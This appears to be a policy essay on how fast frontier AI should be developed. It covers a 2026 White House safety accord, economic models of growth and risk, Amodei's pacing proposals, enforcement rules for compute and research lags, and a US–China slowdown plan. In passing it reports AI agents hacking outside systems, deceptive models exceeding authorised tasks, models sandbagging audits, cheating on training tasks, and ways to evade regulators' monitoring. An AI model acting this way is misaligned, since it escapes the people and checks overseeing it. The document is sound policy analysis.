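American policy shows how acceleration works in practice. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) notes that an executive order on advanced AI came out on 1 June 2026, the day before OpenAI published its proposal for a federal framework. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a White House meeting in August produced a voluntary framework for frontier models. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September.

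Sundar Pichai signed it for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during training and in use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and they should stop models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
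2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to work out common standards. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. None of the four layers specifies a level of danger at which a company must stop training. The companies are to "partner with" their outside auditors, according to the wording quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, and an auditor has some reason to be lenient with a company that chooses and pays it.

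The people in the room disagreed about what they had signed. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Sacks treated the matter as settled, writing that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", Basu reported. Zuckerberg stressed that the public needs to be confident that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The text is compatible with all of these views, because it allows that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Open Magazine also reported that the White House was considering giving the measures legal force.

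Evidence on whether companies can police themselves came out the same day. Basu describes a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If so, the second layer failed, because people inside the company noticed the danger and the company didn't act. However, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic have all disclosed incidents in which their models reached beyond test environments, including four reported by Anthropic. Companies appear to be better at disclosing failures than at preventing them.

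Sacks argued in September that the laboratories don't need Washington's permission to slow down, according to *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026). This is a fair challenge to any one company, and Anthropic's six-week delay shows that a company can meet it. But a laboratory that slows down alone loses ground to those that don't. Amodei's answer is that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law".

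The federal government may not have the final say either. In November, a report commissioned by California's governor recommended giving the state authority to cap recursive self-improvement and order emergency shutdowns. According to Hashim and colleagues, Governor-elect Xavier Becerra says he will work with the legislature on the recommendation from January.

### How speed could lower total risk

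*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) presents a mathematical model for the counterintuitive claim that speed lowers risk. It starts from the premise that standing still can be dangerous, because the world already has nuclear weapons and the means to engineer viruses. If these carry even a 0.1 percent risk of catastrophe each year, and nothing changes, the chance of catastrophe is 63 percent over a thousand years and approaches certainty after that. A civilisation in this position has to develop further to escape the danger.

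Faster development reduces risk first by shortening the time spent at each level of technology. Suppose that the economy has to quadruple before it reaches safety, and that the risk of catastrophe averages 0.2 percent a year until then. At 2 percent annual growth, this would take 70 years, with a total risk of 13 percent. Doubling the growth rate to 4 percent would cut the time to 35 years and the total risk to 7 percent.

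The other effect is that richer people will spend more on safety. A working paper by Aschenbrenner and Trammell (2024) gives two reasons: extra consumption matters less to people who already have plenty, and they have a better future to lose. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains that, in an early version of the model, faster growth can make each year more dangerous for a while but leave fewer dangerous years.

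The hazard formula, which *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reproduces in its own notation, shows when this works. In simplified form, the hazard in a given year is proportional to

Y^a × x^b

where Y is what the economy can produce and x is the share that people consume instead of giving it up for safety. The exponent a measures how strongly growth adds danger, and b measures how strongly sacrifice removes it. Imagine that a society freezes its consumption and puts all further growth into safety. Then x falls as fast as Y rises, and the hazard changes in proportion to Y^(a−b). It falls only if b is larger than a, so safety spending has to be more powerful than growth is dangerous.

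People also have to want to spend that way, and they will if each doubling of consumption cuts the value of an extra dollar by more than half. Suppose that a = 1 and b = 2, that each doubling of consumption cuts the value of an extra dollar by three quarters, and that the value of surviving is fixed. The best policy then cuts the share of output consumed by 37 percent each time output doubles. People still consume 26 percent more, and the hazard falls by 21 percent. If the share consumed stayed the same, the hazard would double.

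A poor society gives up nothing for safety because it needs everything it produces, while a richer one can spare some of its output. Risk therefore rises with growth at first and later falls. Economists call this pattern a Kuznets curve. They use the same name for pollution, which tends to rise as countries industrialise and fall once they can afford to clean up. Acceleration brings society to the point where risk starts falling sooner.

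### When each advance is the danger

The argument so far applies only to state hazard. Moving faster doesn't reduce step hazard, and it increases step hazard if haste makes each step riskier, for example because engineers skip tests. In the simplest case, state hazard is S/v and step hazard is K × v, where v is the speed of progress compared with today's, and S and K are the state and step hazards at today's speed. The total is lowest when v is the square root of S/K.

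The table uses invented figures to illustrate how much depends on the mix of state and step hazards. The first two rows have a state hazard of 0.20 and a step hazard of 0.10 at today's speed. The last row has a state hazard of 0.02 and a step hazard of 0.40.

| Source of danger | Half speed | Today's speed | Double speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mostly state hazard; haste doesn't affect the steps | 39% | 26% | 18% |
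| Mostly state hazard; haste makes steps riskier | 36% | 26% | 26% |
| Mostly step hazard; haste makes steps riskier | 21% | 34% | 56% |

The safest speed in the second row is about 1.4 times today's. In the third it is less than a quarter of today's.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the least risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". In an earlier draft (2024), they say that acceleration usually raises risk only if policy fails badly or if acceleration directly adds to the danger. These are strong results against the view that stagnation is safe, but they don't make a case for going as fast as possible, because growing faster than the least-risk rate would increase risk.

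Frontier AI looks more like the table's last row than its first. If nuclear war and engineered pandemics had a combined hazard of 0.2 percent a year, ten more years of exposure would add about 2 percentage points of risk. Many AI researchers put the danger from superintelligence well above that. The balance changes if models already in use turn out to be the larger threat. Gan makes the same calculation for a single AI laboratory, using the AI Futures Project's judgments. By those estimates, full speed carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, while a plan that does safety research first and delays no milestone by more than a year carries 8 percent, even if research is somewhat less productive than the project expects. The project favours a slow approach, so its figures are not neutral, but they would have to be wildly wrong for full speed to be the safer choice.

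The 2024 draft also argues for "sector-neutral" acceleration, in which safety technology speeds up along with everything else. In Gan's full-speed scenario, safety research gets only a tenth as much compute as work on making models stronger. Adding chips only to the work on stronger models would not be the sector-neutral acceleration that the draft supports.

A commenter in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* objects that the argument for speed fails if the peak of danger is high enough. This is mistaken for pure state hazard, because halving the time spent in danger halves the accumulated hazard, however high the peak. The objection is a good one if risk is only beginning to rise and the world could use a delay to learn. The commenter would prefer to lower the peak by spending more on safety without slowing growth.

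The most damaging objection is to the model's assumption that a society can choose safety once it is rich enough to want it. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of the first version, one participant points out that fear of conquest can drive spending on dangerous technology however rich people become. *The Economics of p(doom)* adds that people may never make the correction if AI's values lock in before anyone recognises the danger. The objection also shows that two arguments for acceleration conflict. If the United States must race because China will, rivalry sets the level of safety, and wealth won't lower the risk in the way the model describes.

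### Speeding up the defences

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, shares Andreessen's view of technology's record but wants to choose what to accelerate. His essay *My Techno-Optimism* (2023) proposes defensive acceleration, or d/acc, which favours inventions that make defending easier than attacking. Examples are air filters, early detection of new viruses, software that programmers can prove free of certain flaws, and tools for checking claims online. Where defence is easy, people don't have to hand power to a government or an AI in exchange for protection, so Buterin expects such a world to be freer as well as safer. In terms of the growth model, he wants to accelerate only the technologies that lower the hazard.

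Defensive and offensive capabilities are hard to separate when the technology is general. Anthropic disclosed on 30 November that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack encryption standards meant to protect privacy for decades. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but VandeHei and Allen report that cryptographers were alarmed enough to form an emergency review group. A stronger model can help defenders find such flaws before an enemy does, but an enemy could use the same ability to attack, so a laboratory that strengthens its model advances both uses.

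Air filters would also do little against a superintelligence that could plan better than the people who installed them. Buterin takes this concern seriously, and in a 2025 follow-up he suggested a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two in an emergency. Defensive acceleration is worth having on any of the three paths, but it doesn't settle how fast frontier AI should be developed.

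### What the case assumes about time and rivals

Andreessen's argument works best if superintelligence is decades away, or if AI spreads slowly through the economy, as people who see it as a normal technology expect. Regulators would then be dealing with fixable mistakes, and each year of delay would give up a lot for little protection. The argument for a democratic lead depends on nearly the opposite assumption, because a lead of a few months matters most if AI improves so quickly that a brief advantage becomes permanent. At that pace, the leader would have very little time to find out whether its own system is safe.

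Trammell and Aschenbrenner's mechanism also takes time, because people have to grow richer, notice the danger and change their laws. The AI Futures Project expects the takeoff period to last 18 months at full speed. Acceleration could still shorten how long people are exposed to older dangers, but growing wealth would be unlikely to change policy before the riskiest steps.

Mechanize and the administration both assume that rivals won't hold back. If China would accept a halt that inspectors could verify, the need for an American lead would be much weaker, and so would the claim that someone is bound to build the technology soon. The administration hasn't tested this assumption. Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

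## The case for building at a governed pace

Supporters of managed development agree with accelerationists that stronger AI could do enormous good, and that a company that stops alone mostly gives its place to a rival. But they want something other than competition to set the pace, such as a law, an outside inspector or an agreement. Many of the best-known supporters run or work for the companies they want to slow down, which accounts for much of the position's influence and most of the suspicion about it.

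### What the employees asked for

The July letter *Pacing the Frontier* says that the leading companies could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. It says society may need "the option to buy time". But every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, so the letter makes a single request, for American help in developing tools that could slow everyone together. The letter is only a few sentences long, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprints it in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

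The letter's signatories hold quite different views. *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, in The Decoder, reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist at the start-up Thinking Machines, would rather the laboratories design the mechanism themselves before the government steps in. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world may soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. His colleague Dean Ball, quoted by Mowshowitz in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, envisions a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate". The letter is therefore weak evidence for any particular policy, but much better evidence that people who build these systems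 expect automated research to speed up AI development soon and are worried about it.

Support was uneven. In *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir (2026), who copied the list on the first day, reports that 533 of the 1,134 signatories worked for Anthropic, 330 for OpenAI, 191 for Google and 62 for Meta. Mowshowitz quotes a tally from the same evening, based on LinkedIn headcounts, in which about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed, against 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google's. Senior people were much more likely to sign than those figures suggest.

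Nate Soares of MIRI complained that the letter was "softpedaling". He argued that if engineers disagreed over whether a bridge had a 2 to 20 percent or a 90 percent chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it immediately, and nobody would begin a joint statement by praising the commute. Mowshowitz accepts much of this but thinks the letter had to be vague to get so many signatures. He is probably right, since people like Sawyer would not have signed a letter that mentioned extinction.

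### Amodei's change of mind

According to Puel's *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* (2026), Amodei still thought in January 2026 that slowing AI was essentially impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back. Two things had changed his mind by 12 September, when he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

Amodei's first reason was recursive self-improvement. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was doing more of the work of building its successors. His second reason was that in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The damage was small, but he fears that within six to twelve months, a swarm of similarly misaligned but more capable agents could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and cause hundreds of billions of dollars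 in damage. The two reasons reinforce each other because faster progress leaves less time to correct a fault before it becomes dangerous.

Amodei's objection to the 2023 pause, that models were too weak to learn from, no longer applies. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study the behaviour they are trying to prevent. He believes that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

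His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team of outsiders the kind of access that employees have. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trains models, as well as the finished product. Amodei's precedent is the bank supervisor who works inside the bank.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
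3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify them.

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and in October it agreed to assessment by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. A month later METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). A government would need this kind of information to set a speed limit, and outsiders would have had trouble getting it without access.

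Antitrust law is an obstacle to coordination between companies because it generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warned that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter even useful cooperation between laboratories, such as joint safety testing. After Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated pause in June, Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, pointed out that antitrust law might prevent it. A statute that slows every company avoids most of this difficulty because the companies don't have to agree among themselves.

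### A law, and a fourteen-day version of it

Amodei's essay of 30 November outlined such a statute. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post about the essay, summarises its five principles:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- The government or licensed outsiders would test models, with the power to block both their release and further training inside the company.
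- Embedded evaluators would become compulsory.
- The wait of 60 to 90 days before a model may help build the next would apply only to significantly more capable models.
- Above certain thresholds of capability, a company could not train or deploy a model without matching gains in safety and security.

All five would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Amodei also wants to let states pass stricter laws in most areas and to keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have complied with the statute (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

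Much of the proposal applies before customers get access to a model. That makes sense if recursive self-improvement is the main worry, because a company could automate its research with a model it never sells. Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which absorbs neutrons in a nuclear reactor to keep the chain reaction from running out of control.

During Anthropic's own 14-day wait, its staff may use a new model for safety and security work, but not for research that would make future models more capable. Anthropic also delayed the start of pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if safety work was still behind. Anthropic used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. It is moving over 100 technical staff from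 capability work to alignment and security, in addition to dozens it had already moved, and has stopped the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Parekh notes that Amodei calls these steps experiments rather than permanent commitments.

The Straits Times attributes the gap between 14 days and 60 to investors, who want new models quickly and had only just bought shares in Anthropic when it went public in November. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had already compared Amodei's position to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour and proposing to slow to 50. After the November essay, he revised the proposed speed to 85.

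Even the longer wait may delay superintelligence by less than it appears to. Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude follow once recursive self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 60 days would then add nearly a year if research stopped during each of them, but the laboratory would carry on with its previous model, which is only slightly weaker. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, modelled the rule's effect during the takeoff period and found that superintelligence arrived about four months later with a 60-day wait and 37 days later with a 14-day one. These figures depend on their model of the takeoff being roughly right, but research would continue during the waits even if it isn't. A short wait can't provide the year or two that Amodei wants, so most of the extra time would have to come from the other principles.

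### Four rules, and what an inspector would have to see

The takeoff model that Gould and Bostock used comes from the AI Futures Project, whose proposals are much stronger than theirs. The group's *How to pace the US frontier*, which it wrote in about a week after the July letter, explains how a government might enforce the four rules that Gan describes. The numbers in the paper are examples.

| Rule | What a regulator must observe | Ways around it |
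| --- | --- | --- |
| Temporary pause: all working compute serves customers | Whether any chips are training or testing new models | Stockpiling data for the restart; making current models cheaper to run |
| Minimum shares: 70% of compute for customers, 25% for published safety research | What each part of the compute is doing, and whether the customers are genuine | Getting useful data back from customers |
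| Research lag: only models at least nine months old may help with AI research | What each AI agent is working on | Disguising research as other work |
| Risk ceiling: for example, 1% per company per month | Nearly everything inside the company, as the basis for a forecast | Pressing the assessors for a lower estimate |

The pause is the easiest rule to enforce because any frontier training an auditor finds is a violation. The group treats it as a stopgap until one of the other rules is ready.

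Minimum shares let a company keep earning money and doing some research. Safety research is hard to tell from capability research, because much of the work is both and the company understands it better than the regulator does. The group would therefore require laboratories to publish their safety work. A laboratory that spent its safety allocation on making models stronger would pay for the computing and then give the results to its competitors, so it would have little reason to cheat. But if laboratories had to publish everything, they would keep their most advanced code out of safety experiments, which would then reveal less about the models that matter. So the group would start with a 5 percent share, allow some redactions, and raise the share to 25 percent once the arrangement was producing useful safety work.

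An auditor would also need to test the company's unreleased models to see whether the shares were slowing progress. A company could train a model to do badly on those tests. The group thinks auditors could catch this by training the model further on the tested tasks, which should bring out any hidden ability, and by having other AI systems search the company's research records.

The research lag works the same way as Amodei's waiting period, but is three to four and a half times longer. Its effect depends on how fast AI is improving. For simplicity, the table treats a model's capability as a single number and shows how many times more capable the newest model would be than the one the laboratory could use for research.

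| Lag | Capability doubles every 12 months | Capability doubles every 3 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days | 1.03 | 1.1 |
| 60 days | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| 90 days | 1.2 | 2 |
| 9 months | 1.7 | 8 |

A nine-month lag would hold research back only modestly if progress is slow but a great deal if it is fast, so no one has to predict the speed in advance. People who doubt that AI will soon improve itself rapidly therefore have little reason to object. The lag would also delay the point at which a model could sabotage research or shape its successor to share its goals, and customers would usually get a model before the laboratory could use it for research. Enforcing a lag would be more intrusive than enforcing compute shares, because auditors would have to look at what AI agents are doing and decide whether it counts as AI research.

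A risk ceiling limits the danger directly. Several outside assessors with employee-level access would each estimate the chance that a company's operations cause a catastrophe over some coming period, and the government would average their estimates. Unlike the other rules, a ceiling would give the company a reason to choose a safer design that costs more to run. It would also give the company a reason to withdraw a misaligned model as soon as anyone caught it misbehaving.

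As an example, the group supposes that the United States could cut the risk from 75 percent at full speed to about 40 percent without falling behind China. With three companies, a 40 percent risk works out to roughly 1 percent per company per month. By comparison, the Federal Aviation Administration allows a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

A monthly ceiling also doesn't limit the total risk. Three companies that each ran a 1 percent risk every month through an 18-month takeoff period would together run a risk of 1 − 0.99^54, or about 42 percent. If the rule stretched the takeoff period to three years, the same ceiling would permit 66 percent. This is again a state hazard, so the ceiling would have to come down as development slowed.

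The group still regards a well-run risk ceiling as the best of the four, but also as the easiest to abuse. A risk estimate is a judgement, so a government could use it against a company it disliked, and bias would be hard to prove. A compute share applies equally to everyone, and an official who ignores a violation leaves evidence. Cruder rules are generally less closely tied to the danger they are meant to reduce, but they are easier to check, which is a good reason to begin with them, as the group suggests.

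### Who would benefit from the rules

David Sacks's charge of regulatory capture is partly about small custom models, and Amodei's outline wouldn't cover companies that make only those. But the outline would cover a start-up about to reach the frontier, so the charge has some basis.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) makes a stronger version of this criticism from the opposite direction. Karpf accepts that Amodei means what he writes but argues that his proposals all suit Anthropic, which already does the testing and auditing it wants the government to demand of others. Karpf would prefer regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission to enforce the law more aggressively and hold companies liable for harm.

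Karpf's sharpest point is that embedded evaluators would lack the power of bank supervisors if they were only a company's guests. The law requires banks to admit supervisors, and regulators can impose heavy fines. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators, when Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. If they earn that much, the money probably comes from people with a stake in the industry. If they earn a fifth of it, many will eventually apply for a job at the company they are evaluating. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron before the energy company's fraud came to light.

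Amodei's reply is mostly in the November essay, which proposes making evaluators compulsory, letting licensed testers block a model and leaving liability in place. On paper, at least, that answers the complaint about legal force, but a statute would still need to settle who pays the evaluators and how to stop them from taking jobs at the companies. The claim that every proposal favours Anthropic is also too strong. A waiting period most hurts the company with the best new model, and Karpf himself says Anthropic is winning the race.

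### Promises that bind one company

Before Amodei changed his mind, his company argued that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" and achieve little else. The same objection applies to a 14-day wait, a six-week delay or any other promise that competitors don't share. A company can also drop such a promise when keeping it becomes expensive.

Amodei answers with what he calls the race to the top. When recruits choose Anthropic for one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This probably works for practices that are easy to copy, but it is less likely to work for delay, which sets a company back further the longer it lasts. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic can get others to follow only by staying near the front, so it also encourages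 them to race towards superintelligence.

Companies sometimes hold back a model even when no law requires it. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety and a signatory of the July letter, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

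This episode shows that a company can let a failed safety test override its plan to sell a model. It is much weaker evidence that a company would slow its own research while its rivals carried on. OpenAI was deciding whether to release a model it had already trained, and a shelved model can still help with research unless the company also forbids that. The public waited about a month longer for a new model than OpenAI had planned, until GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November.

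### Whether a law could arrive in time

In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. A legislature can easily spend four years on one statute. Amodei noted that AI took only that long to go from struggling with a single line of code to doing most of the programming at the leading laboratories.

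California offers an early test. In December a state senator introduced SB 27, which would cap the share of compute that goes to frontier research and impose a lag before a new model may help with that research. Both ideas come from the AI Futures Project, and both rules would begin on 1 April 2027, which is very fast for legislation. In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who have advised one of the bill's sponsors, support it but worry about "too little slowdown, too late". The bill doesn't yet specify the cap or the length of the lag, and independent checks on companies' compute reports would start only in October 2028, eighteen months after the cap. The bill also exempts models below 10^25 FLOP. Because methods improve quickly, a new model under that limit might be better at research than the older, larger ones that the lag allows, in which case a company could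 comply with the law and hardly slow down.

Supporters have two answers to the problem of speed. The AI Futures Project thinks the federal government could order a pause with almost no preparation, because a pause is simple to enforce, and could test more complicated rules in the meantime. A legislature can also give an agency powers to use later. SB 27 would let California's Office of Emergency Services limit the rate of progress in other ways from July 2027, without another vote. This deals with slow legislatures, but it gives wide discretion to officials who may know less than the companies.

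### Staying inside the companies

On 8 October Yoshua Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), whose title directly challenges people who hope to slow the laboratories from within. An engineer who works on safety at a frontier company may make its models less dangerous, but also makes the company more attractive to customers and regulators, and so may speed up the race.

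The July letter is the best evidence for staying. It drew attention because the signatories build frontier models, and most of them could not have signed it if they had already left. The transfers at Anthropic suggest that people inside can also change what a company works on. But Amodei's account of recruitment gives some support to Bengio's advice. If companies copy whatever attracts talented people, applicants could use the same pressure to demand more, by refusing to join any frontier laboratory until it accepted a binding speed limit. This would work only if many of them refused together and less worried people didn't take the jobs.

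### How many months there are to spend

A governed pace makes most sense if the dangerous stage is close but hasn't begun. The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive pacing should start by the time companies would rather dismiss all their software engineers than give up AI. Its members' median estimates for that point range from 2027 to 2030, and they disagree about whether pacing should start now. There is time to test and fix the rules if that point comes as late as 2030, but if it comes in 2027, a law that relies on unverified reports for eighteen months will miss the period it was written for.

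The position also assumes that careful work can make strong AI safe. Amodei believes that with the right choices the risks can become "very small", and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Someone who shares MIRI's view of alignment will expect a slower approach only to delay disaster.

American laboratories compete so closely that voluntary restraint can last only a few weeks or perhaps a few months, but a federal law could slow them all equally. It would not slow China, which Parekh, summarising Amodei, puts at most six to twelve months behind. The AI Futures Project estimates the gap at four to eight months but thinks China would need about a year to close it if American development stopped, since Chinese companies learn a great deal from American methods and from training on the outputs of American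 models. Slowing down while improving security could even widen the American lead, because there would be less to steal.

A four-month delay like the one Gould and Bostock calculate fits within any of these estimates, but the year or two that Amodei hopes for would fit only if China slowed down as well.

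## The case for a negotiated slow approach

An American law could slow American companies by a few months, but an agreement with China might delay AI development by years. The most detailed proposal for using those years is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in July 2026. It is a year-by-year story, with more than a dozen supplements, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence by about a decade. Without the deal, *Plan A* has superintelligence arriving in 2030. The announcement, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, presents the story as a recommendation, not a prediction.

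Kokotajlo and his colleagues see a 5 to 20 percent chance that governments will adopt Plan A or something like it, according to 80,000 Hours' interview with him, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Even if they do, Kokotajlo sees about a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe. He recommends the plan because he thinks people will more likely than not lose control of AI if the race continues.

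### The deal

The story stays close to the present until 2028, when AI becomes the main issue in the presidential election. The winner has to choose among five plans. Under Plan D the companies race. Under Plan C the government slows them by a few months at most, so that they stay ahead of China, and Plan B adds sabotage of Chinese AI projects. Plan S shuts development down. In the sketches of Plans B, C and D, any talks with China fail because the United States won't let China check American compliance, whereas under Plan A it allows those checks.

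| Period | What happens in Plan A |
| --- | --- |
| 2029–2030 | The two countries make a deal, stop frontier training for a time and set up inspections |
| Early 2030s | They raise a shared ceiling on capability, in step |
| Mid-2030s | They stop at AI about as good as the top human experts |
| Until 2040 | These AIs work on alignment and on most other problems |
| About 2040 | Governments hand over limited authority, and superintelligence follows |

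In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote small parts of the plan but speaks for himself, gives two reasons China might sign. Its leaders would share American worries about disruption and loss of control, and an enforced tie would be better for them than losing the race, as they are now.

The deal has four principles. Governments would ban runaway recursive self-improvement, so that AI kept improving at roughly the pace of recent decades. Companies would publish nearly everything about how they train their models but keep the weights and customers' conversations private. Firms in many countries could then catch up with the frontier. If the deal collapsed, the two sides would destroy the chips added since it began. Each government would regulate its own companies while the other watched.

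The publication rule is the most surprising, since the MIRI draft would make it illegal to publish much of the same research. Plan A aims to let outsiders see which values a company trains into its models and whether its methods are safe. It also aims to slow the search for better algorithms, because companies have less reason to fund discoveries they must give to their rivals. Plan A favours improving AI through more chips instead, since a secret project can't copy a data centre the way it can copy an algorithm.

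A reader commenting on AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* described an objection to this reasoning. Scientists like to publish, so a company that lets them publish may attract better scientists and make faster progress. Romeo Dean, a co-author, found this objection compelling when a podcast host raised it, and accepted that regulators would have to do most of the slowing.

The fourth principle addresses a danger that the deal itself creates. If companies build data centres for years and the deal then breaks down, the race restarts with perhaps ten or a hundred times as much compute. The researcher Tom Davidson calls this extra compute "dry tinder", according to *Additional research for Plan A*. To remove it, each country could put its new data centres where its rival could destroy them without killing anyone, such as American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. Alternatively, each side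 could hold a switch that disables the other's chips. Companies would be very reluctant to let a rival destroy or disable billions of dollars' worth of equipment. A variant of the deal that limits the supply of chips instead of the algorithms would leave less extra compute and be easier to enforce, and the project's team would like someone to work it out in similar detail.

Kokotajlo imagines ongoing cooperation, like that between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War, rather than a treaty that both sides sign and then carry out separately. The two countries' staffs were in constant contact during the war, though the Soviets still spied on the Manhattan Project.

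### Expert-level AI and the work on alignment

In the early 2030s, companies such as Anthropic and Alibaba train stronger models up to the shared ceiling. By the middle of the decade, the best AIs match top human experts in nearly every profession, and both governments stop raising the ceiling. The authors chose this level because a human expert can still judge whether such an AI has done a job properly. In the meantime, safety depends mainly on containing the AIs in guarded data centres and monitoring them constantly. Nobody involved expects these measures to hold a superintelligence. In reply to a sceptic, one author said the halt would have to come sooner if containment failed at a lower level of capability.

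Kokotajlo expects the contained AIs to be somewhat misaligned at first, for instance sometimes dishonest. Researchers would study them by changing the training, observing how the behaviour changed, and developing better ways to read what a model is thinking. They would also have time for work that a racing company skips. Some of the programming exercises now used in training can probably be passed only by cheating, and removing them all isn't companies' top priority. A company might also be tempted by a design in which models reason in a form that people can't read. If that design were five times as efficient, as Kokotajlo supposes for illustration, only a company with time to spare could refuse it.

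Kokotajlo thinks a couple of years of this could produce AIs that behave honestly in every situation anyone has tested. Nobody could guarantee their honesty in untested situations, so the AIs would then look for a design that came with such a guarantee. He doubts that human researchers alone could find one in ten years. But a billion AIs thinking at a hundred times human speed would do 100 billion researcher-years of work every year, and he finds it plausible that they would succeed within a few years.

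That total probably overstates what the AIs could do. Experiments take computing time, however fast the AIs think, and people would have to check at least the final design. The AIs would also have to be as honest as they seemed, since AIs with a hidden flaw could build it into their successors. Alexander gives this stage about ten years, but the scenario's dates leave only about five between the halt and 2040. The shorter period matters less than it appears, because the halt can continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved.

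Once people are very sure that the AIs are aligned, governments give the AIs the final say over a few matters, such as whether to launch nuclear weapons, while human leaders still make policy. The AIs then start work on superintelligence. Alexander writes that the scenario sets this in 2040 for the sake of the story, and that if the AIs wanted until 2100 to be sure, people should give them that time.

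### The danger of going too slowly

A longer delay before expert-level AI would give human researchers more time. But agreements break down over time, and Alexander regards this as the biggest risk of going too slowly. The American and Russian treaties START and New START together lasted a few decades, but Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. The United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran after less than three years. If a deal over AI had a 3 percent chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 26 percent chance of collapsing within ten years and a 78 percent chance within fifty. Some agreements do last, such as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, but that treaty lets the great powers keep their nuclear weapons.

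A government could also cheat from the start. The paper estimates that inspectors might miss about 1.5 percent of existing chips, and calculates that a secret project using them would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. It therefore calls for the two countries to finish the work they need the deal for within a decade or two.

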